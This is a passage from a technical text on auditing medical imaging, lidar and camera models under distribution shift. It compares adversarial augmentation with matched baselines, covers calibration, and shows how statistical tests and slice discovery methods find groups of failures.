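External validation means testing a medical model on patients from an institution that supplied none of its training data. In a recent example, the COVID-BLUeS study of lung ultrasound described earlier, models trained elsewhere were 65% accurate, only 13 points better than diagnosing every patient with COVID-19. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) cites work by Mårtensson and others, who tested a model on MRI scans from several groups of patients and found that it performed much worse where scanners and protocols differed from those in the training data.

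Single figures like these combine the effects of image appearance, disease prevalence and labelling, which each need a different remedy. The COVID-BLUeS accuracy can't be broken down this way, but an auditor who plans ahead can separate the three effects, as a hypothetical example shows.

A model has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity at its home hospital, where half of the test patients have cancer, so its accuracy is 87.5%. At a new hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. The model correctly classifies 60 of them and 840 of the 900 others, so its accuracy is 90%.

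**Prevalence.** Accuracy is higher at the new hospital, but the model misses 40% of cancers there, up from 20%. Accuracy rose because a larger share of the patients are healthy, and the model classifies healthy patients more reliably. If sensitivity and specificity had not changed, accuracy at the new hospital would have been 93.5%. Comparing the hospitals on sensitivity and specificity removes the direct effect of prevalence and leaves a 20-point drop in sensitivity to explain.

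**Labelling.** The auditor next asks one panel of readers to relabel the new hospital's cases by the home hospital's rules, without seeing the model's output. Suppose the panel changes only 15 labels, all for borderline lesions that the model missed and the home hospital would have called benign. The model has then caught 60 of 85 cancers, a sensitivity of 71%, so about 11 of the 20 lost points came from a difference in labelling. Readers on a panel also disagree with each other. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* notes that a widely used set of brain-tumour scans merges several experts' outlines into one reference, and that experts persistently differ over where a tumour ends. Their disagreement limits how high a model can reliably score against such a reference.

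**Appearance.** The remaining 9 points or so may come from the scanner, or from patients whose tumours are smaller or whose other illnesses make the images harder to interpret. The cleanest way to find out is to image the same people on both machines, close enough together that their disease hasn't changed. This is practical for ultrasound and MRI. For X-rays and CT it would mean extra radiation, so the auditor can instead compare patients matched for age, tumour size and reason for referral, or scan a phantom, an artificial object with known contents, on both machines. The auditor can then apply the measured differences in noise and contrast to the home hospital's labelled images. This makes a better simulated test than a generic severity level, because the size of the change comes from the scanner that the model will have to work with.

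## Measuring whether augmentation makes errors worse under shift

When image contrast changes, an adversarially trained model can lose less accuracy than an ordinary one and still make more mistakes, because it made more before the change. Anyone claiming error amplification, meaning that an error grows under shift, therefore needs to state the measure and baseline used. The auditor also needs the matched model described earlier, which differs only in lacking the augmentation.

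### Three measures that can disagree

Write $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{shift}}$ for the share of cases a model gets wrong on unaltered and on shifted data. Let $A$ stand for the augmented model and $O$ for the ordinary, matched one. The three measures are

$$\text{accuracy fall} = e_{\text{shift}}-e_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{e_{\text{shift}}}{e_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \text{matched difference} = e^{A}_{\text{shift}}-e^{O}_{\text{shift}}.$$

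Yin and colleagues published enough detail to calculate all three on CIFAR-10-C. Their ordinary network misclassified 3.74% of clean images, and their adversarially trained network misclassified 12.75%. Each pair of figures in the table lists the ordinary network first, and a positive matched difference means the adversarially trained network made more errors.

| Corruption | Error, % | Accuracy fall, points | Error ratio | Matched difference, points |
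|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10.0 and 27.4 | 6.3 and 14.6 | 2.7 and 2.1 | +17.3 |
| Contrast | 17.8 and 23.0 | 14.0 and 10.3 | 4.7 and 1.8 | +5.2 |
| Brightness | 5.1 and 13.0 | 1.3 and 0.2 | 1.4 and 1.0 | +7.9 |
| Shot noise | 32.3 and 17.3 | 28.5 and 4.5 | 8.6 and 1.4 | −15.0 |

In fog, the adversarially trained network loses more accuracy than the ordinary network, but its ratio of fog error to clean error is lower, only because its clean error is more than three times as high. Under contrast changes, it has a smaller accuracy drop and a lower error ratio, yet it misclassifies about five more images per hundred than the ordinary network. Brightness changes hardly affect its accuracy, but it still makes two and a half times as many errors as the ordinary network.

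The matched difference matters most for a release decision, because it shows which model would be wrong more often in the new conditions. The drop in accuracy shows how far the home test overstates performance. The error ratio is the least useful of the three, since a developer could improve it by making the model worse on clean data.

An auditor can also split the matched difference into a cost the augmented model pays everywhere and a part that the shift adds:

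$$e^{A}_{\text{shift}}-e^{O}_{\text{shift}} = \big(e^{A}_{\text{clean}}-e^{O}_{\text{clean}}\big) + \big(\text{fall}^{A}-\text{fall}^{O}\big).$$

The disadvantage of adversarial training is 9.0 points on clean images. Fog adds 8.3 points, bringing it to 17.3, while a contrast change reduces it to 5.2.

Two averages of the same results can also lead to opposite conclusions. Over all 15 corruptions, adversarial training raised mean accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but it also raised mean corruption error, which is 100 for the ordinary network by definition, to 108. Mean corruption error averages the ratios of the two networks' errors on each corruption, so multiplying a small fog error by 2.7 outweighs halving a large shot-noise error. The adversarially trained network did better on eight corruptions and worse on seven, so an auditor would want to see all 15 results.

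### Why noise gets easier and fog gets harder

Yin and colleagues explained this pattern by frequency. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. The researchers added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, at a fixed strength, and recorded the error. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network far more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest ones. With random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one.

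Pixel noise has much of its energy at high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes act mostly on low ones. One explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and depend on broad patterns, which fog then distorts. Yin and colleagues trained a network with a filter in front of it that removed fine detail, and it behaved similarly. Its accuracy was 74.5% on shot noise, compared with 67.7% for the ordinary network, and 81.9% on fog, compared with 90.0%.

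The same researchers found a limit to this account. They trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency profile as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that natural images hold so much of their information at low frequencies that a network can't easily learn to ignore disturbances there. An auditor can use frequency to choose which corruptions to test first, but not to predict the results.

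Later work mostly supports the asymmetry. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that augmentation acting on high frequencies considerably improves robustness to noise and blur but also considerably worsens performance on clean images, and that robustness to fog, haze and contrast is harder to achieve. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes two 2019 studies, one by Yin and colleagues, that found adversarially trained models sensitive to low-frequency noise. RTDA, the medical method examined earlier, was trained with contrast shifts, so its contrast results can't be used to test the account.

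Not all augmentation has this trade-off. In Yin and colleagues' tests, AutoAugment, a learned mixture of ordinary image changes, beat the ordinary network on 14 of the 15 corruptions, even after they removed its brightness and contrast operations. It also did slightly better on clean images. An auditor should ask for a second comparison model, trained with a varied set of ordinary augmentations, because the adversarial method may beat no augmentation and still lose to an alternative that takes less compute.

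### A trade-off measured on medical images

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) makes the matched comparison on five medical tasks from the MedMNIST collection: colon tissue slides (PathMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), abdominal CT slices (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). It examines how much medical classifiers depend on nonrobust features, patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the pixels can make indicate another class.

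For each task, Mouton and colleagues trained three networks of the same design. The first was an ordinary classifier. The second was trained with TRADES, using a penalty weight of 5, ten steps of PGD and a budget of 4 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The third learned from nonrobust features alone. To build its training set, they took each training image that the ordinary network classified correctly, picked another label at random, attacked the image until the network gave that label, and kept the new label as if it were correct. A specialist would see ordinary-looking images with the wrong labels, because only the faint attack patterns match the new labels. A network trained on this set can beat chance on real test images only if such patterns carry information about disease or tissue.

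It beat chance on all five tasks. Balanced accuracy was 59.2% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. These fragile patterns are useful at the home hospital, so training that discourages them lowers accuracy there. The TRADES networks kept between 57% and 74% balanced accuracy under AutoAttack, while the other networks misclassified nearly every image.

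The researchers then tested all the networks on the corrupted images of MedMNIST-C and averaged the results over the corruptions. For two tasks, they report results on both clean and corrupted images.

| Task | Ordinary, clean | TRADES, clean | Ordinary, corrupted | TRADES, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

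All three measures agree that TRADES reduced the damage. On PathMNIST the accuracy fall is 63.7 points for the ordinary network and 30.3 for the TRADES one, the error ratios are 6.6 and 2.3, and the matched difference is −20.9 points. The choice between the networks is still open, because the ordinary one is better on clean images and the TRADES one on corrupted images. It depends on the share $q$ of cases that arrive corrupted. The two have equal expected accuracy when

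$$88.55(1-q)+24.89\,q = 76.08(1-q)+45.78\,q,$$

which gives

$$q = \frac{88.55-76.08}{(88.55-76.08)+(45.78-24.89)} = \frac{12.47}{33.36} \approx 0.37.$$

The TRADES network is the better choice on PathMNIST only if more than about 37% of slides are corrupted in this way. If 10% were corrupted, the ordinary network would average 82.2% and the TRADES network 73.1%. For OctMNIST, the same calculation gives a threshold of $10.30/43.48$, or about 24%.

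This calculation assumes that every case is either clean or as badly damaged as the average MedMNIST-C image, that all errors cost the same, and that balanced accuracy is the right summary for the clinic's mix of diseases. If milder damage alone halved the TRADES network's lead on corrupted slides, the break-even share would rise from 37% to 54%. The calculation also only ranks the two networks, and a classifier that is right on 46% of corrupted slides should fall below the pass mark regardless of how the other one scores.

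The TRADES network did best under corruption on every task except PneumoniaMNIST, which uses chest X-rays. The network trained only on nonrobust features performed well on corrupted X-rays, so those features apparently survive the corruptions in that test, and discouraging their use brings less benefit. Mouton and colleagues plot the corrupted X-ray results without stating the figures, so readers cannot calculate a break-even share from the text. If the ordinary network leads on both clean and corrupted X-rays, no such share exists and the ordinary network is the better choice for any mix.

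The images in this study were only 32 by 32 pixels, far too small to show much of the detail a radiologist uses. All the shifts were artificial, and the study tested one convolutional design and did not cover detection or segmentation. The networks were also not trained with augmentations designed to resemble the corruptions, and Mouton and colleagues say such training could narrow the gap. Averaging over corruptions could also hide a loss on contrast, of the kind that Yin and colleagues found, behind a large gain on noise. The results are good evidence that the trade-off occurs in medical images, but they don't show that the 37% figure would hold in a hospital.

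### When adversarial training strengthens a spurious feature

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make a model depend more on spurious features, which are cues that go with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. A hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray is one example. Blurring the image leaves the marker associated with the same diagnosis, but moving the model to another hospital can break that association.

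Their argument starts from a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from features $x$ with weights $\theta$. An attacker whose change has an $\ell_p$ norm of at most $\epsilon$ can move the prediction by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(|y-\theta^{\top}x|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2\Big],$$

and training against the attacker favours weights with a small $\|\theta\|_q$. Suppose the data contain a core feature, which really determines $y$, and a spurious feature that is nearly a copy of it. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each, and predict almost equally well on the training data.

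Against an $\ell_2$ attacker, $q$ is 2, and splitting the weight lowers the norm from 1 to $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx 0.71$. Training favours the split because the attacker has to spread the budget over two features and so has less influence. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, $q$ is 1 and the norm stays at $0.5+0.5=1$, because the attacker can change both features by the full budget. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, it needs a weight of only one sixth to contribute half of the prediction, and the norm falls to 0.67. Moayeri and colleagues likewise conclude that, in general, training with $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacks increases reliance on spurious features, while training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks does so only when the spurious features have the larger scale. A bright marker on an X-ray could be such a feature, since a change of 8 grey levels would hardly alter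 it but might hide a faint lesion.

They tested the idea on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, covering two architectures, two norms and five budgets. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, which keeps objects with their usual backgrounds, fell roughly in proportion to clean accuracy. It fell further on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint, so this result alone can't show that backgrounds caused the larger drop.

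A cleaner test pasted objects onto new backgrounds taken from images of the same class or random images. When the backgrounds were switched from same-class to random, an ordinary ResNet50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and a ResNet50 adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models had a larger accuracy gap between the two sets than the ordinary models, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models did. Most of the adversarial training described so far uses $\ell_\infty$ budgets, for which this evidence is mixed.

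In another experiment, they tinted CIFAR-10 images so that the tint helped to predict the class, then trained ordinary networks on them. The more strongly tint and class were correlated, the more accurate the networks were under attack, provided the test images had the same correlation. Good adversarial accuracy can therefore come partly from a spurious feature. An auditor who suspects such a feature should repeat the attacks on images where it no longer matches the label.

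Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for conditions under which perturbation helps instead. In their model, each case has a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it with probability $\zeta$. Both features follow Gaussian distributions. The separability $m$ of a feature measures how far apart its two clusters lie relative to their spread. If a linear classifier gives the core feature a relative weight of 1 and the spurious feature $\tau$, its accuracy is

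$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 \pm \tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2 m_2}}\right),$$

with a plus sign for cases where the cue agrees with the label and a minus sign where it conflicts. Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

When $m_1=m_2=1$, a classifier that ignores the cue ($\tau=0$) is right on 84% of both agreeing and conflicting cases. With $\tau=0.5$, it is right on 91% of agreeing cases and 67% of conflicting ones. If 95% of the training cases agree, using the cue raises training accuracy from 84% to 90%, so ordinary training leads the classifier to use it. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, using the cue lowers accuracy from 84% to 79%. The effect of adversarial perturbation depends on whether it raises or lowers $\tau$.

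To find out, they fitted a classifier, used it to perturb the training data in one step, and fitted a second classifier to the result. An $\ell_\infty$ attack moves every feature by the same amount, so it removes a larger fraction of the separation from a weakly separated feature. If the core clusters lie at ±2 and the spurious clusters at ±1, an attack of 0.5 moves them to ±1.5 and ±0.5. The core feature keeps three quarters of its separation and the spurious feature keeps half, so the second classifier has reason to rely more on the core feature. If the spurious clusters are instead at ±2 and the core clusters at ±1, it has reason to rely more on the spurious feature.

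Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with the theory. Perturbing with $\ell_\infty$ attacks improved accuracy on balanced test data when the cue was only moderately associated with the label, or when the association was strong but the core feature was easier to separate than the cue. When the association was strong and the cue was easier to separate, both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbation reduced accuracy. Standard adversarial training, with a fresh attack at each step, gave similar results, but all the data were synthetic and all the classifiers linear. Wang and colleagues also note that separability is hard to measure in real images, so an auditor can't use the theory to predict whether augmentation will help or harm a given product. The auditor can instead run both the augmented and the matched model on cases where the suspected cue conflicts with the label, such as X-rays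 of healthy patients from a hospital whose marker usually accompanied pneumonia in training.

### Deformed cars and worst-case weather

The strongest evidence in favour of adversarial augmentation comes from lidar. Lehner and colleagues trained detectors on KITTI, a dataset recorded in Germany, with and without the deformed cars described earlier. They then tested the detectors, without retraining, on Waymo, a dataset of American roads recorded with a different sensor, and on CrashD, their synthetic collection of unusual and damaged cars. The table gives average precision for cars, with the figure for ordinary training first in each pair.

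| Test data | PointPillars | Part-A² |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, moderate difficulty | 77.1 and 77.1 | 79.2 and 79.3 |
| Waymo | 40.9 and 44.6 | 49.8 and 56.1 |
| CrashD, normal undamaged cars | 65.2 and 68.0 | 83.1 and 88.8 |
| CrashD, rare damaged cars | 22.5 and 30.4 | 52.3 and 61.3 |

Both detectors improved with augmentation on every shifted set. On unshifted data, the only loss was 1.2 points for PointPillars on KITTI's easy cases. The study required a box overlap of 0.7 on KITTI and only 0.5 on Waymo, so the fall from KITTI to Waymo understates the effect of the shift. The matched difference is the right measure here because both versions of a detector were scored at the same threshold on each dataset.

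The deformations probably helped because they resembled the shift in the test. Cars on American roads and crashed cars differ from German cars partly in shape, and the method trains on new shapes that a laser scanner could plausibly record. Four other adversarial methods, which moved, added or removed points with fewer restrictions, left PointPillars slightly worse on Waymo than ordinary training did. Their attacks hid 86% to 100% of the cars, compared with 63% for the deformations. A stronger attack can therefore make worse training data, so a developer's attack success rate is not evidence of robustness to shift.

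In a related task, Lehner and colleagues trained a model to label every lidar point, and the augmentation raised its mean score on Waymo from 29.4 to 37.7. Both the augmented and unaugmented models used the strength of each laser reflection, which varies from sensor to sensor. A model trained without either that input or the augmentation scored 37.4, and adding the augmentation then raised the score by only 3 points. An auditor should check whether removing an unreliable input would produce most of the gain.

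Camera evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (2021), Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained networks to turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. They prepared nine simple image changes, including blur, noise, lens distortion and shifts in colour or brightness, each at several strengths. In each round, they trained on the original images and on images altered by each change at the strength that most hurt the network's performance at that point. On one driving dataset, this raised mean accuracy by 2.1 points on clean images and by 13.8 points on seven simulated corruptions absent from training, among them snow, fog and frost. AugMix gained 8.9 points on the same corruptions but lost 5.2 on clean images.

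These gains may not carry over fully to real weather. The corruptions left out of training included motion blur and fog, which resemble the blur and brightening used in training. Mean accuracy also averages over six tolerances, the widest of which counts a steering angle up to 75 degrees off as correct. In the CIFAR-100-C results that the paper takes from the AugMix study, ordinary adversarial training had almost no benefit, with an average error of 55.2% against 55.6% for standard training. Adversarial training seems to help more with corruptions when it searches among changes that could occur in real camera images than when it searches among tiny pixel changes.

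### Robustness lost during fine-tuning

Many developers take a network that someone else has trained on a large image collection and fine-tune it on their own data, which can change its robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) followed 231 models through fine-tuning with seven methods. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, accuracy with several methods reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 1 grey level rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end.

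Robustness to a change of domain, such as from photographs to clip art, instead rose early and then levelled off, closely tracking ordinary accuracy. Of the methods compared, updating every weight gave one of the poorer trade-offs between accuracy and resistance to attack, but the best accuracy on unfamiliar domains, at about 73%. Updating only the last layer gave the lowest accuracy on those domains, at about 61%.

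Li and colleagues did not test adversarially trained models, so their study can't show how quickly robustness from adversarial training would disappear. It still gives an auditor reason to distrust robustness figures measured before fine-tuning. If a hospital supplier fine-tunes a robust network on its own scans, the auditor has to repeat both the attack and the shift tests on the final weights. The training record should also state how the supplier chose the final checkpoint, because choosing by clean accuracy alone can discard a more robust one.

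### Classes and patients that lose

An average gain can hide a loss for one class of object. In the lidar labelling task, Lehner and colleagues' deformations of cars hardly changed the mean score on the home dataset, from 64.4 to 63.9, but the score for bicycles fell from 47.2 to 33.4. The bicycle score is the number of points that both the model and the correct labels assign to bicycles, divided by the number that either does. On Waymo, the same augmentation raised the score for cars by 10 points and left bicycles at about 5. Deforming cars to look like bicycles to the model instead raised the bicycle score on the home dataset to 54.3. The class chosen for the attack therefore affects which classes benefit, so the auditor should calculate the matched difference for every class.

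Class sizes may matter too. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the best possible robust classifier has its lowest clean error when the classes are close to equally common. Screening data are far from balanced, so robustness could increase clean error more there, although the result concerns overall error and doesn't show which class would have the extra errors.

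There is less evidence on patient groups. Wang, Pan and Wang cite earlier research in which adversarial training reduced fairness, but the medical study by Mouton and colleagues compares imaging tasks and gives no results by age, sex or ancestry. The background experiments suggest that training could harm a minority of patients by strengthening a cue that matches the diagnosis for most patients but is misleading for that minority.

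Suppose augmentation raises a model's overall sensitivity on a new scanner from 80% to 83%. Sensitivity rises from 81% to 85% in a group that makes up 90% of the cancer patients, but falls from 71% to 65% in the remaining 10%. The overall figure improves even though the model now misses more cancers in the smaller group.

A test set with 50 cancers from the smaller group would show this as a net loss of about three, which could easily be chance. The number of cancers needed to detect the loss depends on how often the two models disagree. If the matched model alone finds 10% of the group's cancers and the augmented model alone finds 4%, an auditor needs about 300 cancers for an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation requires each model's answer for each patient, because an auditor can't tell from two overall percentages how often the models disagree.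 It also covers only groups that the auditor has named in advance. The next section describes methods for finding unknown ones.

### Confidence under shift

A model that becomes less accurate on a new scanner does less harm if its confidence also drops, because a doctor or monitoring system then has some warning. Lehner and colleagues caution that current models tend to stay extremely confident on unfamiliar objects, even when they are wrong. Neither Lehner and colleagues' detection scores nor Mouton and colleagues' balanced accuracies show whether adversarial augmentation reduces this overconfidence, so the auditor has to measure calibration separately.

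The drop in accuracy under shift gives a first estimate of how overconfident a model becomes. If a model's average confidence equals its accuracy on the original data and does not change under shift, its confidence will exceed its accuracy by exactly the drop in accuracy. With the PathMNIST figures, and treating balanced accuracy as accuracy, the excess would be 64 points for the ordinary network and 30 for the TRADES one. The true excess may be smaller, because real networks usually become somewhat less confident on damaged images. Under the contrast changes in Yin and colleagues' tests, the same reasoning gives 14 points for the ordinary network and 10 for the adversarially trained one, although the adversarially trained network made more errors. A model can therefore be better calibrated under shift but less accurate, so an audit should report both calibration and accuracy.

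The comparison is fair only if both models are first corrected by the same method. A common one, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen on validation data. If the score for cancer exceeds the score for no cancer by 4, the model gives cancer a probability of 98%. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers this to 88% and leaves the predicted label unchanged. The auditor should fit the constant for each model on clean data from the home hospital, then keep it fixed for the shifted tests. If the auditor refitted it on the new hospital's data, the tests would measure a different product from the one that hospital will receive.

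The decision threshold should stay fixed too. If a new scanner halved every predicted probability, the ranking of patients and the AUC would be unchanged, but a cancer that scored 0.8 on the original scanner would score 0.4 and fall below a threshold of 0.5. The auditor therefore compares the two models' sensitivity and specificity on the new scanner, using the thresholds set for the original one.

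## Finding groups of failures and their causes

The tests so far give the auditor error rates and a long list of cases that the model got wrong. To repair the model or restrict its use, the developer needs to know which errors share a cause. The auditor therefore groups the errors, proposes a cause for each group and checks it on cases not used to propose it.

### From a list of errors to a suspected cause

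The auditor first puts every test result into one table, with a row for each case. Each row records the model's answer and confidence, the label, the test condition and whatever else is known about the scene or patient. The table should include correct answers too, because without them the auditor can't tell whether 30 missed cyclists are a tenth of all the cyclists tested or nearly all of them.

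Some of the model's apparent errors will be mistakes in the labels. Readers who can't see the model's output should check the labels on all the apparent errors and on a sample of the cases the model seemed to get right. Suppose a cancer classifier disagrees with the label on 200 of 2,000 scans, and the readers find that 40 of those labels are wrong. Correcting them lowers the error rate from 10% to 8%. If the readers also check 200 of the 1,800 scans on which model and label agreed, and find two wrong labels, then about 18 of the 1,800 labels are probably wrong. The model was also wrong on those scans, so its real error rate is closer to 8.9%.

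The auditor ranks the remaining errors by the severity ratings set before testing and begins with the most harmful. Each group of errors needs a proposed cause specific enough that a test could show it to be wrong. For example, if the detector misses cyclists when a street lamp is directly behind them, it should find more cyclists at the same distance without the lamp, and a test drive can check that. "The detector struggles at night" is too vague to predict much.

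### Errors removed, kept and introduced

Comparing the augmented model with its matched model case by case shows which errors the augmentation may have caused. For example, an auditor could test both models on the same 1,000 pedestrians and cyclists in fog, counting each person once.

| | Augmented model finds | Augmented model misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched model finds** | 850 | 30 |
| **Matched model misses** | 50 | 70 |

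The augmented model removed 50 errors, kept 70 and introduced 30, so the miss rate fell from 12% to 10%. McNemar's test, which suits paired results like these, uses only the 80 people on whom the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other. With $b$ for the errors removed and $c$ for those introduced, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(50-30)^2}{80} = 5.0,$$

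which gives a p-value of about 0.025. An exact calculation, safer when there are few disagreements, gives about 0.03. A test that treated the two sets of results as separate samples would give about 0.15 and miss the difference.

The auditor then looks at which cases are in each cell. Suppose cyclists account for 4 of the 50 errors that augmentation removed and 16 of the 30 it introduced. The augmented model makes 20 fewer errors overall but misses 12 more cyclists. McNemar's test on those 20 cyclist disagreements gives a p-value of about 0.01, but the auditor picked out cyclists after seeing the results, so the finding still has to be tested on new data.

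Some introduced errors do not come from augmentation, because two ordinary models trained from different random seeds also make different errors. If a second training run of the matched model misses 25 people whom the first run detected, 30 introduced errors in the augmented model are unremarkable. Groups of errors that recur in several augmented runs but in no ordinary run are more likely to come from augmentation. False alarms need a separate table, in which the auditor pairs boxes that the two models draw in the same place.

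### Grouping by known properties

The simplest way to group cases is by properties already recorded, such as the time of day, the scanner or the patient's age. These groups match the operating conditions, so the developer knows what data to collect. But image datasets rarely include every property that matters, such as whether a pedestrian wore dark clothes.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to fill such gaps. CLIP labelled each image with properties from a list that safety experts could write, and a search program then looked for single properties or pairs of properties associated with high error.

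CLIP makes mistakes, and these usually make a weak group look stronger than it is. Let $p$ be the share of cases labelled "dark clothes" that really show dark clothes, and $q$ the share of the other cases that really don't. If the model's error rate is $e_S$ for dark clothes and $e_N$ otherwise, the error rates in the two labelled groups are mixtures:

$$e_C = p\,e_S + (1-p)\,e_N, \qquad e_{\neg C} = (1-q)\,e_S + q\,e_N.$$

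Solving for the true rate gives

$$e_S = \frac{q\,e_C-(1-p)\,e_{\neg C}}{p+q-1}.$$

With $p=0.6$ and $q=0.95$, observed miss rates of 22% and 11% imply a true miss rate of 30% for dark clothes. When $p+q$ is close to 1, the labels carry almost no information, so the auditor should discard the group. A person can estimate $p$ and $q$ from a small sample; Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 images per property.

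The correction was tested on a classifier that had to recognise people in 202,599 portraits of celebrities. The classifier was 94.4% accurate but often mistook a person in a hat for an object. Its true error rate for women in hats was 69%. The estimate based on CLIP's labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%.

The formula assumes that the perception model does equally well whether or not CLIP labels a case correctly, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this does not always hold. A distant, half-hidden pedestrian is hard for both models, so on driving data the corrected figure is an estimate that auditors should check against a sample of real labels.

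### How automatic slice discovery works

Slice discovery methods look for groups of failures that nobody has thought to list. They need held-out data because, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out, deep networks usually fit their training data so well that few errors remain to group.

*Domino* (2022) introduced one of the best-known methods. An image-text model such as CLIP first turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images lie close together. The method then fits a set of overlapping clusters to the embeddings, the labels and the model's predictions together. With $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ for its label and $\hat{y}_i$ for the prediction, it chooses the clusters $S_j$ that maximise

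$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(u_i\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat{y}_i\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

The first two factors favour clusters of similar-looking images. The bracketed term favours clusters whose members have the same label and the same prediction, for instance cancers that the model classified as benign. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to shared mistakes and less to resemblance. The method then describes each cluster with the phrases whose embeddings lie nearest to it.

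*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) adapted Domino to chest X-rays by adding radiology reports and scan records to the embedding. Each cluster was described by words that were more frequent in its reports than in those of correctly classified patients with the same diagnosis. In one experiment the word was "portable", but the model's weakness was frontal X-rays, which portable machines take. A developer who read the description literally might have blamed the machine.

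### How often the discovered slices are real

Researchers often test these methods on models with a known weakness. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) used four image collections with two known error groups each. For each group, they took the discovered slice that matched it best and counted how many of the slice's ten most typical images belonged to the group. On ordinary networks, Domino averaged between 44% and 75%, depending on the collection. Spotlight, which looks for dense regions of high loss, averaged between 0% and 25%.

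Ten typical images can also misrepresent the whole slice. On bird photographs, 53% of Domino's ten most typical images belonged to the known group, but only 5% of the full slice did. Konforti and colleagues' own method scored between 78% and 100% on the ten-image measure. It works only on models that first predict named concepts, such as "long beak", and then use them to predict the answer, so it needs training data with concept labels.

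Liu and colleagues tested slice discovery on chest X-rays by planting three kinds of failure and comparing the results with simply pooling all the errors. When positive side-view X-rays were rare in training, 62% of a slice's ten typical images came from the weak group, compared with 30% of the pooled errors. When a medical device in the image was a misleading cue, the figures were 57% and 47%. When some training labels were wrong, both were 67%, so clustering the images gave no improvement. The slice discovery figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they describe the best of up to five slices in each run, and picking the best slice requires already knowing which group is weak.

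An auditor who doesn't already know why a model fails has to look at a group of images and decide what is wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to do this for a detector of everyday objects. Each student saw 12 groups of images and described where the detector did badly. The researchers then collected images matching each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

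They found enough images to check 136 descriptions, and 70 of these (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for slices from Domino, 49% for slices from another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random collections was statistically significant. The images came from the pool that the algorithms had searched, so newly collected data might confirm fewer descriptions.

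Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a slice's images clearly belonged together. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the errors within a group and leave out the successes. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 200 cyclists in red jackets, which is its usual miss rate. A slice containing only those 20 would look like strong evidence of a problem with red jackets. The three students who saw the same slice all agreed on its meaning only a quarter of the time.

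### Why a slice needs a separate confirmation set

A large enough search will find bad slices in a model that has none. Suppose a model gets 10% of all cases wrong, whatever their properties. A slice of 40 cases should then contain about four errors. The chance of ten or more is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{40-k} \approx 0.005.$$

A low p-value is less convincing when it comes from a search over many slices. A slice with ten errors has an error rate of 25% and a p-value of 0.005, but a search over 200 independent slices should produce about one result this extreme by chance, and has a 64% chance of producing at least one. Searches of this size are easy to run. Nine yes-or-no properties, taken alone and in pairs, give 162 slices, although these overlap and so aren't independent.

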